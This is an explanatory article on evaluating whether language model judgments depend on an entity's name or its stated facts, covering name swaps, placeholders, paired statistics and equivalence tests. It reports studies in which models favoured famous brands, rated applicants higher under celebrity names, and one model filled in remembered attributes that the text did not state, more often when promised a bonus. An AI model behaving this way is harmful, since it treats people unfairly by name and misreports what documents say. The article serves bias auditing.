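# Removing names from model evaluations to test whether judgments follow the name or the properties

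## What does it mean for a judgment to follow a name rather than properties?

People increasingly ask language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to screen job applicants, rank products, compare drugs or assess political parties. The prompt usually contains both a name and some facts, and the model's judgment may depend on either. Researchers try to separate their effects by changing or removing the name, keeping the facts the same, and comparing the answers.

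*Incumbent Advantage* (Chu and Hou, 2026) gave three commercial models a description of a buyer and two packs of AA batteries with identical specifications, one branded Duracell and the other given an invented brand name. If the names made no difference, the models would choose each brand about half the time, but they chose the invented one less than 1% of the time. The result was nearly the same for USB cables, with Anker as the real brand. However, when the invented battery had a slightly better customer rating, the models chose it 67% of the time.

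An entity is whatever the model judges, such as a person, company, product, drug, party, country or another model. In this example, the entity is the battery brand. An entity's properties are the stated facts about it. A name effect is the change in a judgment when only the name changes, and a property effect is the change when only the facts change. The models showed both effects with the batteries, since they responded to ratings and followed the name when the ratings were equal.

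### What a name is to a language model

Before a model processes a name, a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are short pieces from a fixed list. The model turns each token into a string of numbers that it reworks layer by layer. "Eiffel tower" can become three tokens: "Eif", "fel" and "tower". In a standard collection of labelled names, 87% take two or more tokens, according to *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski, 2025). "Fel" means little by itself, so the model has to link what it has learned about the tower to the combination of tokens.

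Morand and colleagues tested whether models treat the tokens of a name as a unit. They took the model's internal numbers at the last token of a name and trained a short prompt that gets the model to write out the full name from those numbers alone. The best models rebuilt up to 65% of names exactly. The same procedure worked 9% of the time on random three-token stretches of text. Success depended most on how often the name occurs in training text, and less on how many tokens it has. The models were small, so the percentages may not hold for current ones.

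Training also links a name to the facts, opinions and other names that tend to appear near it. These links, called token associations, are part of the model's parametric knowledge, which is everything it learned in training and can recall without the prompt supplying it. "Parametric" refers to the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Duracell's reputation is parametric knowledge, unlike the star rating, which the prompt supplies.

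A model can react to a name as known or unknown, apart from any particular fact about the person or thing it names. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into separate components, and found components that track whether the model recognizes an athlete or a film as something it can recall facts about. Artificially changing the strength of these components could make the model refuse questions about known entities or make up attributes for unknown ones.

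Names also show which facts belong to which applicant when a prompt describes several. Models can still mix these facts up. *Slot Machines* (2026) reports that open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, score near chance on sentences such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food", though recent frontier models parse them properly. Deleting the names makes it harder to tell which facts go together, which is a reason to replace each name with a placeholder such as "Applicant A".

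### What a name can carry

A name can lead a model to draw on knowledge of a specific entity, signal that a person belongs to a group, or serve as indirect evidence of quality. A comparison that detects one of these effects can easily miss another.

Models know about specific people well beyond the most famous. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) tested three models on public figures and found that they recognized nearly all of them, including those in the third with the fewest page views, and recalled their gender and age correctly more than 97% of the time. The models also matched slightly altered spellings to the right person, so changing a letter or two does not conceal the person's identity. The usual test presents the same facts once under the real name and once under an invented name that is plausible but belongs to no known entity. If the judgment changes, either the model's knowledge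 of the real entity or the mere familiarity of its name has affected it.

A name can also suggest group membership, even when it belongs to no one the model has heard of. To an American reader, "Lakisha Washington" suggests a Black woman, and models can draw the same kind of inference. The method in *Who Does This Name Remind You of?* (2026) has a model recall famous people with the same or a similar name, then uses their nationalities to estimate that of the person named. Using an invented name does not remove this signal, since the name still sounds male or female, Korean or Nigerian. Testing for it requires enough names from each group that the quirks of individual names average out.

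The names also must not belong to famous people. In *What's in a Name?*, Haim, Salinas and Nyarko (2024) audited GPT-4 and other models with 40 names, using "Washington" as the surname for Black-sounding names and "Becker" for White-sounding ones. They left out "Denzel Washington" because of the actor.

How common a name is can also distort the comparison. In *Examining the Causal Effect of First Names on Language Models*, Jeoung, Diesner and Kilicoglu (2023) swapped first names in multiple-choice questions about everyday social situations, assuming that a model should reason the same way about Alice as about James. In the older models they tested, rare names produced more divergent answers than common ones, even after the models were trained on the task, while switching between male and female names made no significant difference. If one group's names are rarer than the other's, an evaluator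 could mistake an effect of rarity for an effect of race or gender.

A name can also be a reason to expect quality. Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026) point out in *The Popular Get More Popular* that established brands often come with consumer trust and better quality control. A shopper comparing two batteries with labels that are identical except for the brand might choose Duracell for those reasons. Whether a model makes an error by doing the same is a separate question.

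These associations go beyond fame. In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) found that 102 models usually answered Nike when asked to name a running shoe brand but Brooks when asked to recommend one. The two answers differed in 26 of 42 product categories, and the recommended brands were mostly smaller ones with a specialist following. A name may be standing in for missing information about quality, in which case its effect should shrink once the prompt supplies that information. To test this, an evaluator has to vary the facts in the prompt as well as the name.

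The battery result does not distinguish between these possibilities. Chu and Hou acknowledge that their design does not separate how often a brand's name occurs in training from what the model learned about the brand. They argue against a general penalty on unknown names, because a small rating advantage was enough for an unknown name to beat the real brand and because Anker was harder to beat than Duracell. This counts against a strong penalty, but a better rating would also outweigh a mild penalty that only breaks ties.

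### Why the difference matters

A judgment that follows the name can be unfair to anyone whose name isn't known. Monaco and colleagues distinguish brand popularity bias, a preference for market leaders over smaller brands, from brand familiarity bias, a preference for brands the model knows over unfamiliar ones when the content is equal. To measure familiarity bias, they had four models rank five product pages and changed only the names on one of them. That page ranked 3.21 on average under its true brand and 3.65 under an invented one, where 1 is the top. The gap is less than half a position, but a company founded after the model's training faces it regardless of how good its product is.

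Because a known name can improve a page's ranking, a seller can benefit from using another brand's name. In the same experiment, the page ranked 0.19 positions higher under an unrelated real brand than under the invented brand, even though the real brand was less popular than the page's own. The gain is small, but a false label takes very little effort to write.

Evaluators can mistake recall for reasoning. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) wrote 12 questions about each of 100 Wikipedia article introductions. They then produced ten more versions of each text with fictitious people, places, dates and numbers, keeping the text's structure and the reasoning steps the same. On reasoning questions whose answers change with the text, all nine models scored 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points lower on the fictitious versions.

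When the text gave no support for an answer, the models rarely took one from parametric knowledge. Only 1.0% to 3.2% of their wrong answers to these questions matched the real-world answer, so such memory shortcuts seem to explain little of the drop. Familiar material seems to have helped the models reason in some way that the experiment does not identify. The numbers and dates changed along with the names, so the drop is not purely a name effect. Still, a model's high score on questions about the Apollo program partly reflects its earlier exposure to the subject.

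### Audits and blinding before language models

Social scientists faced the same problem with human judges. Since the civil rights movement, researchers have run audit studies in which they send pairs of actors to seek the same job or home. The actors are matched in looks and behavior and differ mainly in race or gender. But actors are hard to match exactly, and they know what the study is about. Correspondence audits use written applications instead, a method British researchers were already using around 1970 to study the treatment of minorities.

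In the best-known correspondence audit, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 fictitious resumes in response to more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. They chose first names that birth records showed to be distinctively White or distinctively African-American, then asked people in Chicago which race each name suggested. They dropped Maurice and Jerome because many people did not identify them as African-American, and assigned the remaining names to resumes at random.

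Employers called back 9.65% of applicants with White-sounding names and 6.45% of those with African-American-sounding names, with 2,435 resumes in each group. This name effect of 3.20 percentage points (a ratio of 1.50) was about as large as the effect of eight extra years of work experience.

Bertrand and Mullainathan also varied resume quality to measure the effect of properties. A better resume raised the callback rate by 2.29 percentage points for White names and by 0.51 points for African-American names, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. When they ranked the resumes by a statistical prediction instead of their own judgment, better resumes raised callbacks for both groups, but still by about twice as much for White names (6.42 points against 3.23). The name therefore changed both the overall callback rate and how much a better resume raised it.

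It is harder to establish what employers inferred from the names. Names whose bearers tended to have less educated mothers did not receive fewer callbacks, which suggests that employers were not inferring a poor background. Rarer names did not do systematically worse either, which is evidence against a dislike of unusual names. Haim and colleagues note that an audit of this kind identifies only the effect of a name, which correlates with race but is not race itself.

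A later and much larger audit of human employers, by Kline, Rose and Walters in 2022, found a gap of 1.6 points across 108 large American firms. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, used the same design but replaced the employers with language models. They gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of candidate profiles that differed only in the name.

Blinding hides the identity of whoever is being judged instead of varying it. In some orchestras' auditions, the panel cannot see who is playing. In a 2000 study, Goldin and Rouse used the switch to these blind auditions to estimate how much sex discrimination there had been before. Some journals and conferences also hide authors' names from reviewers.

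Changing a name leaves the task as it was and shows how the model's judgment differs between one name and another. The replacement can be an invented name or the name of another real entity, in which case the test is a name swap. Removing the name instead shows how the model judges from a placeholder or a functional description such as "a large battery maker". A firm may want a screening tool to judge this way. But a difference between the named and nameless versions combines the effect of removing a bias with the effect of losing any useful information the name carried.

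Neither invented names nor labels like "Company A" provide a perfectly neutral baseline, because invented names are unfamiliar and people don't normally write about companies as "Company A". Some deployed systems also need names. Haim and colleagues give the example of a customer chatbot, which may serve people better when it has their names.

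## How is an anonymized evaluation built, and what does each comparison measure?

An anonymized evaluation gives a model several versions of the same item that differ only in how they refer to the entity. Real texts identify their subjects in many places, so the evaluator has to replace other identifying references as well as the name, without changing the facts. The evaluator also has to choose which versions to compare, because each pair measures something different.

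### Writing items as templates

A template is a text with a slot in place of each name. Filling the slots with different names produces versions that are otherwise identical. Monaco and colleagues tested how brand names affect rankings by turning real product pages into templates. They replaced the brand, product and technology names, the product codes and the web address with slots.

In a trial run, four models ranked the five real pages. The researchers chose to alter the page whose average rank was closest to 3, the middle position. A page that always comes first cannot rise under a better-known name, so a test on it could only detect a fall.

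Other evaluators generate templates from scratch. For *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) had a model write about 1,000 templates for each task, each with enough evidence to determine the right answer. In one template, X's funding claims do not hold up when partners ask for verification, so the right label is "not credible" whether X is Sweden or Algeria. If the label changes with the country, the evaluated model has made an error. A changed ranking of two similar products is harder to call an error, because the text does not establish which is better.

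Generated text is easy to control but may not resemble the text models process in practice. Elbouanani and colleagues therefore compared their results with those from news articles, tweets, financial texts and fact-checks. For one Llama model, the scores of entities in generated and real texts correlated at 0.88 to 0.98, where 1 is perfect agreement. They had first rewritten the real texts to remove clues such as gender and geography, which probably raised the agreement. They also warn that small changes in wording can shift the scores, so an evaluator needs many phrasings of each item.

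### Finding and replacing every name

A text can name one entity in several ways. For example, Ozempic is a brand name for the drug semaglutide, which its maker also sells as Wegovy. An evaluator who masks only "Ozempic" may leave "semaglutide" or "Wegovy" in the text.

Pronouns also need slots, and Jeoung and colleagues used separate ones for the subject, object and possessive forms ("she", "her", "her") so that a sentence stayed grammatical when the name changed. But if "he" becomes "she" along with the name, the comparison mixes the effects of the name and the pronoun. To measure the pronoun's effect separately, they kept a name such as Pat and changed only the pronouns.

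Software finds most names but not all. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes an attempt to train models on text without names, using an automatic detector that missed 10% to 13% of mentions. The missed names were more often rare ones, so in a comparison between a famous brand and an obscure one, such a tool could hide the famous name and leave the other visible. Even if a detector had only an independent 10% chance of missing each mention, it would leave at least one name in about 65% of texts with ten mentions, so a person should read every item.

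Each entity needs its own replacement name, used at every mention. If "Company A" becomes "Company B" halfway through a text, the model can no longer tell which facts belong together. Related words have to change too. When Tighidet and colleagues invented a place name, they also used a matching word for its inhabitants.

An invented name must not belong to anything real. Tighidet and colleagues searched Wikipedia and the web for each candidate. Monaco and colleagues used brand names that had no Italian web domain and shared no distinctive word or root with the real names. A model may still treat an invented name as familiar. In *When the Text Is Silent*, two of the three models marked 14% to 20% of the invented names as belonging to a specific person they recognized. An evaluator can prompt the model with each candidate name alone and discard any that it marks as recognized.

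The same study gave each public figure up to four control names. One kept the first name, one kept the surname, one differed from the full name by a single edit, and one was unrelated but matched the figure's region and gender. These controls help locate the source of a name effect. For example, if a judgment changes under the famous full name but not under the same first name with another surname, the gender suggested by the first name cannot explain the change.

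Placeholders have to be neutral. *Structured but Fragile* (2026) tested models that scored strategies for defending a computer network. When the researchers relabelled a poor strategy "optimal defender" and changed nothing else, it often scored at least as high as the optimal strategy. Even "Product A" may seem to rank above "Product B", so the evaluator should assign each letter to each product equally often.

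### Checking that the facts stayed the same

Filling a template leaves the surrounding text unchanged, but many evaluators also rewrite sentences to remove clues or to make a replacement fit. Monaco and colleagues had a model rewrite their pages in three styles for a separate test of writing style. They accepted a rewrite only if it kept every slot and number unchanged and its length was within 15% of the original. A different model then compared the two texts, and the rewrite passed only if that model found no added or missing facts. For six of the 24 questions, the rewrite in one of the styles failed these checks three times and needed a targeted correction.

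Automatic checks can miss inconsistencies between facts. Tighidet and colleagues also replaced numbers, so they wrote rules to keep the altered texts consistent. For example, if a text reports fourteen casualties and that number is changed, the numbers of injured and dead must add up to the new total. An AI agent drafted the templates, rules and questions, and 15 people reviewed them. Almost half of the question-and-answer pairs needed human correction, and the work took around 200 hours for 100 documents. Changing only names requires fewer rules, but this error rate is a good reason not to trust an automatic draft.

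### Randomizing order and repeating runs

Models can favor an option because of its position. In the experiment by Monaco and colleagues, the altered page had an average rank of 3.27 when it came first in the prompt and 3.54 when it came last. That difference is more than half the gap they found between the true brand and an invented one. They used ten orders in which each page appeared equally often in each position, so the effect cancelled out.

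Answers also vary by chance because most models choose words partly at random. According to *evalci* (2026), a software library for analyzing evaluations, two runs of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. It therefore helps to run the same version of the test twice and compare the results, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does with two samples from one model. If two runs with the name "Duracell" differ by three points, a three-point gap between Duracell and an invented brand is weak evidence of a name effect.

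Repeating each question reduces this noise, but only up to a point. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, considers questions that range evenly from very easy to very hard. Asking each question twice instead of once cuts the variance of the average score, a measure of its uncertainty, by a third. Asking it four times cuts the variance by half, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. The remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of questions, so after a few repeats it is better to add new questions.

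Some evaluators set the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its answers, to zero. Miller advises against doing this just to reduce noise, because it can change what the test measures. Suppose a name change lowers the probability of a "yes" from 80% to 60%. At zero temperature the model answers "yes" both times, which hides the effect, while a smaller change from 51% to 49% would flip the answer. Zero temperature makes sense when the deployed tool will run that way. Otherwise, evaluators can collect repeated answers or, where the model provides them, use the probabilities directly, as Elbouanani and colleagues did.

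### What each pair of versions isolates

Suppose a model is asked to rate Ozempic from a sheet of trial results. The original version names the drug. A name swap exchanges the names on the results for Ozempic and Trulicity, a competing drug. Other versions replace the name with an invented one, such as "Tavrembi", or a placeholder, such as "Drug A". The replacement can also be a category label, such as "a diabetes drug", or a functional description, such as "a weekly injection that mimics a gut hormone to lower blood sugar". The last version gives the name without the trial results.

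| Versions compared | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Original name and invented name | Knowledge of the entity, together with the familiarity of its name |
| Original name and name swap | Preference between two real names, plus any reaction to facts that do not fit the new name |
| Original name and placeholder | Everything the name contributed, including useful information, plus any reaction to the label |
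| Invented name and placeholder | Reaction to a label in place of an ordinary-looking name |
| Placeholder and category label | Effect of stating the category, if the other facts leave it out |
| Category label and functional description | Effect of the additional facts in the description |
| Functional description and original name | What the name adds to a statement of what the entity is or does |
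| Name alone and placeholder alone | The model's opinion of the name before it sees any facts |
| Name alone and name with facts | How far the facts move that opinion |

Combining several comparisons can divide a name effect into parts. In the experiment by Monaco and colleagues, a page lost 0.44 positions when invented names replaced both its brand and product names, but 0.14 when it kept its true brand name. The brand name therefore accounted for the other 0.30.

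They also tested whether a mismatch between name and text could explain the results. A page written for one brand may look odd under another, even if the model prefers neither brand. They compared the true brand with two other real brands, using an invented product name in every case. The page ranked 0.08 positions lower on average under the other brands, but the uncertainty interval ran from −0.02 to 0.20, so the mismatch may have had no effect. Inventing the product names may have helped limit any mismatch, since they were equally unfamiliar in all three versions.

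Evaluations in which models judge one another often compare original names with placeholders. *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (2026) has models score other models twice, once with their names visible and once as numbered experts. It compares each judge's score with the average from the other judges to show whether that judge scores one model unusually high. But each model keeps the same expert number throughout, so a preference for "Expert 1" would look like a preference for the model with that number. Assigning the numbers at random would prevent this.

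### How specific a description should be

A functional description can be too precise to hide the name or too vague to support a judgment. "A diabetes drug" hides Ozempic's identity well because it also fits metformin, insulin and many others, but it omits facts that a medical judgment may need. For example, under Ozempic's US label, patients with a history of a rare thyroid cancer should not take it, while metformin carries no such warning. A model advising one of these patients about "a diabetes drug" lacks the information to answer, so its advice could differ from its advice about Ozempic even if it has no bias towards the name.

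"A drug that mimics the hormone GLP-1" restores the missing fact and still fits several products. Adding that patients inject it once a week narrows these to a handful, and adding that US regulators approved it for type 2 diabetes in 2017 leaves only Ozempic. A model that can identify the drug from this description may respond as if the prompt had named it.

An evaluator can start by listing only the facts that the task requires. A treatment decision often depends on the drug's mechanism and dosing, but rarely on its approval year. The evaluator can then ask the model to guess the drug, to check whether the description is anonymous. Sometimes the necessary facts identify the drug, so no description can be both complete and anonymous. A name swap may work better then, because it does not require hiding the drug's identity.

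### Calculating the name effect

The simplest measure is the paired difference. For each item, the evaluator subtracts the score under one name from the score under the other:

dᵢ = score of item i under name 1 − score of item i under name 2

The name effect is the average of these differences, d̄, over all n items. Its standard error, which measures how much the average would vary from one set of items to another, is

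standard error = √( Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² / (n(n − 1)) )

The average difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval. Pairing makes the estimate more precise because an item that is hard under one name tends to be hard under the other, and subtracting the scores removes this shared difficulty. By Miller's formula, if two sets of scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference. Scores on two versions of the same text should correlate more strongly than that, which would reduce the variance further.

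Ravideshik and Kejriwal (2026), in *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment*, studied models that judge whether two database records describe the same thing. They report the average drop in score after a change such as anonymizing the names. They also report the share of items that lose more than two points out of ten, which can reveal large changes in a few items that the average hides. A third measure, the rank correlation between old and new scores, shows whether the items stay in roughly the same order. They interpret a drop as reliance on names over other evidence. In this task, however, a shared name is good evidence that two records match, so some of the drop may reflect lost information.

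With many entities, the evaluator can compare each one with the average. Elbouanani and colleagues first calculate a score for each entity in each template, then standardize it:

entity score = (score with this entity − average over all entities) / standard deviation over all entities

This comparison shows which names do better or worse than others in the same text. Because the entity scores in each template always average zero, testing whether names in general raise or lower the judgment would require a placeholder version.

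When the model chooses between two products, a name swap gives both a name effect and a property effect. Call the share of choices that go to one specification sheet "own" when both products carry their own names, and "swapped" when the names trade places:

name effect = (own − swapped) / 2

property effect = (own + swapped) / 2 − 50

### A worked example with invented numbers

In this example with invented numbers, a shopping assistant compares the specification sheets of two pairs of headphones, one from a famous brand and one from a small rival, for 400 buyers. It chooses the famous brand's sheet for 80% of buyers when both products carry their own names. When the names are swapped, it chooses the same sheet, now under the rival's name, for 40%. When the products are labeled "Product A" and "Product B", it chooses that sheet for 60%.

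If neither the names nor the facts mattered, the sheet would win 50% of the time. Suppose that its facts add P points and the famous name adds N points to whichever sheet carries it. The two named versions then give

50 + P + N = 80

50 + P − N = 40

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 2N = 40, so the name effect is 20 points. The 40-point difference counts the name effect twice, because the famous name helps this sheet in one version and its competitor in the other. Adding the equations gives P = 10, so the property effect is 10 points above chance. If this account is right, the sheet should win 50 + 10 = 60% of the time under placeholders, which matches the observed result.

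Now suppose the placeholder result is 70%. The facts seem to add 20 points when the names are hidden but only 10 when they are visible, so the effects of names and facts can't simply be added together. With one independent answer for each of 400 buyers, the 10-point gap has a margin of error of about 5.5 points, so sampling error is an unlikely explanation. With 50 buyers, the margin would be about 15 points, and sampling error could easily explain the gap.

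Using log-odds instead of percentages does not remove the discrepancy either. Statisticians often use log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of an event divided by the chance of its opposite, because effects measured in percentages do not add neatly near 0% or 100%. Averaging the two named results on the log-odds scale predicts a placeholder result of 62%, still well below 70%.

The model may have recognized the famous brand from its sheet. If this restored half of the 20-point name advantage, the placeholder result would be 50 + 10 + 10 = 70%. The placeholder version would then overstate the property effect as 20 points instead of 10.

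A mismatch between the name and the sheet would change the conclusion. Perhaps the sheet describes a feature that only the famous brand offers, and the model gives the sheet less weight when it carries the rival's name. The facts could then contribute 20 points and the name only 10, while the mismatch could subtract 20. This also produces 80%, 40% and 70%, but with half the name effect.

The model may also give the facts less weight when the names are present. To distinguish these explanations, the evaluator could remove the distinctive feature, if it matters little to buyers, and run all three versions again. The placeholder result should fall towards 60% if recognition was the cause, and the swapped result should rise towards 60% if the mismatch was the cause. If neither changes much, the names may be weakening the effect of the facts.

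### Testing whether names and facts interact

A name can change how much a model values better facts. To measure this, the evaluator needs a weak and a strong set of facts under each name:

interaction = (strong − weak under name 1) − (strong − weak under name 2)

An interaction of zero means that better facts help equally under both names. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's audit of human employers, a better resume helped applicants with White names more, and the interaction was 1.78 points. An evaluator who tested only one level of resume quality would have missed it.

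The same calculation, often called a difference in differences, can show whether changing the prompt alters the name effect. *When the Text Is Silent* uses it to compare the gap between famous and invented names before and after adding an instruction.

The evaluator can also express a name effect as the improvement in a property that would cancel it:

offset = name effect / gain per unit of the property

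In the headphone example, suppose each extra hour of battery life on the rival's sheet raises the rival's share of choices by 5 percentage points. Four extra hours would then offset the famous name's 20-point advantage. An even split would take six, because the famous brand's sheet also has better facts worth 10 points.

This calculation assumes that each hour has the same effect, which may be wrong. A small difference in battery life might have no effect on a model's choices, while a difference above some threshold has a large one. Testing the calculated offset directly is safer. With four extra hours for the rival, the famous brand's sheet should win about 60% of the time under its own name. If there is an interaction, the evaluator should use the gain measured under the less favored name, because the product with that name is the one that has to improve.

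Direct tests can also set an upper limit on the offset. In Chu and Hou's battery experiment, a slightly better customer rating was enough to put the invented brand ahead. Assuming that a higher rating never hurts, a smaller increase than the one they tested would have produced an even split.

### Testing yes-or-no decisions

When a model accepts or rejects applicants, most pairs usually get the same decision under both names. Only the pairs with different decisions contribute to the name effect. If b is the number of pairs in which only name 1 gets a "yes", and c the number in which only name 2 does, the name effect is (b − c) / n. McNemar's test asks whether b and c differ by more than chance would explain:

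χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

If the names made no difference, χ² would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time. Gao and colleagues applied this test to their 24,024 pairs of candidates. With GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, only the candidate with the White-sounding name got a "yes" in 953 pairs, and only the candidate with the Black-sounding name got one in 443. Both candidates got the same decision in the other 94% of pairs. The name effect is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points, and χ² is about 186.

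McNemar's test detects a consistent preference for one group of names. If names changed 1,000 decisions in each direction, the test statistic would be close to zero even though 2,000 decisions had changed. The evaluator should therefore report the number of changes in each direction (b and c) separately, and compare their total with the number of decisions that change when the same prompt is run twice.

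### Resampling whole items

The formulas so far treat every item as independent, but many tests reuse a job posting, product page or question. Gao and colleagues, for example, made four pairs of candidates for each posting. Four results from one posting give the evaluator less information than four from different postings, because they all reflect whatever is unusual about that one job.

A common solution is the bootstrap. The evaluator draws whole items at random from the original set, allowing repeats, until the new set is the same size. Each item is kept together with all its names, orders and repeated answers. The evaluator recalculates the effect, repeats the procedure many times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval. Gao and colleagues did this 2,000 times with 6,006 postings and obtained an interval of 1.82 to 2.43 points for GPT-3.5-turbo.

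Ignoring the grouping can make a result look far more certain than it is. On one reading test, Miller found that the standard error tripled once the calculation accounted for questions sharing a passage. Monaco and colleagues collected 38,400 rankings in their main experiment from only 24 questions. When they resampled the questions, the 0.44-position advantage of the true names had an interval of 0.23 to 0.69.

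Resampling items gives little evidence about whether other names would produce the same result. An audit with 500 job postings and two names tests many jobs but only one pair of names. With more names, the evaluator can also check how much the effect varies among them.

With so many possible comparisons, some will look significant by chance. *When the Text Is Silent* explored 300 public figures, then fixed ten main comparisons before testing them on another 695. In the first set, a famous name raised one model's leadership rating of applicants by 0.36 points on a ten-point scale. In the second set, the increase was 0.15 points and was no longer significant after a correction for the number of tests.

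### What it takes to show that a name has no effect

A non-significant result does not show that the name had no effect, because the test may have been too small or too noisy to detect one. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, recommend testing whether the effect is too small to matter. The evaluator chooses a margin, such as three percentage points in either direction, and checks whether the whole 90% confidence interval for the effect lies inside it. The interval is 90% because the procedure combines two tests, one for each direction, each with a 5% chance of error.

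Suppose another model in the headphone test shows a name effect of 1 point, and the shop considers anything under 3 points unimportant. If the 90% interval runs from −4 to 6, the result is inconclusive, because the name could still matter. If it runs from −0.5 to 2.5, the evaluator can conclude that any effect is too small to matter to the shop. An interval from 0.4 to 1.6 would support the same conclusion, even though it excludes zero and so shows a real effect.

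The margin should depend on how the result will be used. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, bases it on the smallest effect worth caring about. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (2026) adds that the margin should be in the same units as the effect. For a hiring tool, the margin could be the smallest gap in callbacks that would lead the employer to change the tool. Drug regulators use a fixed standard, requiring a 90% interval for the ratio between two drugs' absorption to lie between 0.80 and 1.25.

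Evaluators have to set the margin before they see the results, or they could choose one wide enough to contain the interval. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) took its margins from the data, so it claims only to have ruled out larger effects, not to have shown equivalence. The same limit applies to the finding by Monaco and colleagues that rewriting a page improved its rank by 0.02 positions, with an interval from about 0 to 0.05. This rules out an average gain larger than about 0.05 positions, but whether a gain of that size is negligible depends on what a seller would do with it.

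Equivalence tests can also check whether the texts used in an evaluation match in quality. In *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), people compared the quality of paired texts on a five-point scale, where 3 meant equal. Every average fell within 0.06 of 3, and the tests confirmed equivalence within the 0.30 margin the researchers had set in advance. An evaluator who rewrites a text to hide a name could use this method to show that the new version is as good as the original.

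Even a precise average of zero can result from effects that cancel out. A model might favor famous brands of headphones and penalize famous brands of insurance by the same amount. An evaluator can claim that names make no important difference in either market only if the separate interval for each market lies inside the margin.

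## When does a model fall back on what it knows about a name?

A model can recognize a name without using what it knows about the bearer. Whether it uses that knowledge depends largely on the text, which may contradict what the model learned in training or leave out the fact needed to answer the question. A conflict test covers the first case, because the name suggests one answer and the stated facts support another. Testing the second case requires a text for which the only correct response is that the answer is unknown.

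### Texts that contradict or omit a fact

*When the Text Is Silent* compares the two situations. For each of the 995 people whose English Wikipedia articles drew the most views over a year, the researchers wrote short texts about an ordinary person with the same name. One version contradicts the celebrity's life outright, for example by describing a 58-year-old plumber in Winnipeg. A subtler version gives a birth year and mentions fixing leaking pipes. The silent version says only that the person has joined a community choir and practises every evening, and a fourth version states the celebrity's real attributes. The researchers also used each text with the control names.

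Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna then labelled the person's occupation, country, age bracket and gender. The prompt told them to use only what the text stated or clearly implied, and to answer "cannot determine" otherwise.

No model chose the remembered label when the text contradicted it. When the text gave no information about the attribute, GPT-5.6 Luna gave the celebrity's occupation 17.0% of the time, age bracket 14.9% and country 6.8%. It never gave these answers under an invented name, so these percentages are also the name effects. For instance, it labelled Sheryl Crow an entertainer from a text that mentioned only long walks and a vegetable garden. The other two models answered "cannot determine" every time for these three attributes.

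GPT-5.6 Luna gave 359 unsupported labels, and 354 of them were true of the celebrity according to the public database Wikidata. A researcher who checked the labels against an encyclopedia would find 98.6% accuracy and no sign of a problem. But nothing in the text showed that this Sheryl Crow was the singer. A dataset meant to record what documents state would contain facts that the documents leave out, and only for people with famous names.

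The effect depended on the full name. Control names that shared only the first name or the surname produced no memory shortcuts, and names one edit away from the real one produced them about 1% of the time. Lasting fame mattered more than page views. The occupation effect was 30.7 points for figures who drew steady attention through the year and 7.3 points for those whose attention spiked in a single month. The difference between the most-viewed and least-viewed thirds of figures was not significant.

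GPT-5.6 Luna also took no shortcuts for the 14 people it failed to recognize. This fits the explanation but is only weak evidence for it, since at a rate of 17% we would expect just two or three shortcuts.

Recognizing a person does not by itself make a model fall back on what it knows about them. Gemini 3.8 Flash recognized 98.8% of the figures, slightly more than GPT-5.6 Luna did, and never filled in a missing occupation, age or country. The models differed in how they handled a text that left out these details, not in whether they knew the person.

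Most people are much less exposed than these 995. In *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, Li and Shi (2026) asked 36 models about 4,685 people, products and other entities. They counted an entity as recognized only if the model gave a specific, correct fact that was not in the question. About one model in eight recognized a typical gold medalist of the International Mathematical Olympiad, compared with 87% for open-source software projects. An unknown person who shares a celebrity's name is still exposed.

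### Pressure to answer, and ratings of applicants

Adding one sentence to the prompt made GPT-5.6 Luna rely on memory more often. A warning that experts would check the labels and that inaccurate annotators would lose their place on the project raised the occupation effect from 17.0 to 25.7 points. With a promised bonus for every specific label instead, the effect was 29.3 points. Both increases replicated in the confirmation set.

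The bonus rewards the model for avoiding "cannot determine", so its effect is unsurprising. The warning's effect is more troubling because the warning looks like a request for care. If the model interprets accuracy as being right about the world, it makes sense to supply the remembered fact, which is usually right. Asking the model to work fast had a smaller effect, about 3 points for occupation. None of these sentences made the models override contradictory text more than 0.1% of the time, and the other two models hardly reacted to them even when the text didn't give the answer.

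The researchers then presented similar texts as notes on job applicants and asked for a 1-to-10 rating of each applicant's suitability for senior leadership, based only on the note. The sparse notes described hobbies such as baking bread. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave applicants with invented names an average of 1.08. A celebrity's name added 0.28 points, even though the same model had never filled in a missing occupation. It may be easier for a model to avoid naming a job than to keep a name from influencing a score.

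GPT-5.6 Luna's overall increase of 0.22 points did not replicate in the confirmation set. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave nearly everyone a 5, whatever the name. The averages do not show whether every rating rose slightly or a few rose a lot. That difference would matter if an employer interviewed only the top candidates.

A celebrity's name could affect the rating even when the celebrity was not the applicant. Adding that the applicant had once briefly met the celebrity at an airport raised GPT-5.6 Luna's rating by 0.19 points on sparse notes and lowered it by 0.25 points on detailed ones. Replacing only the applicant's name would not remove this effect.

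### What masking and a reminder cost

Replacing the name with a placeholder completely removed GPT-5.6 Luna's shortcuts for occupation, age and country. So did adding a reminder that the person might share a name with a public figure but was not that figure. With either change, accuracy on texts that did state these attributes stayed at 99% or higher.

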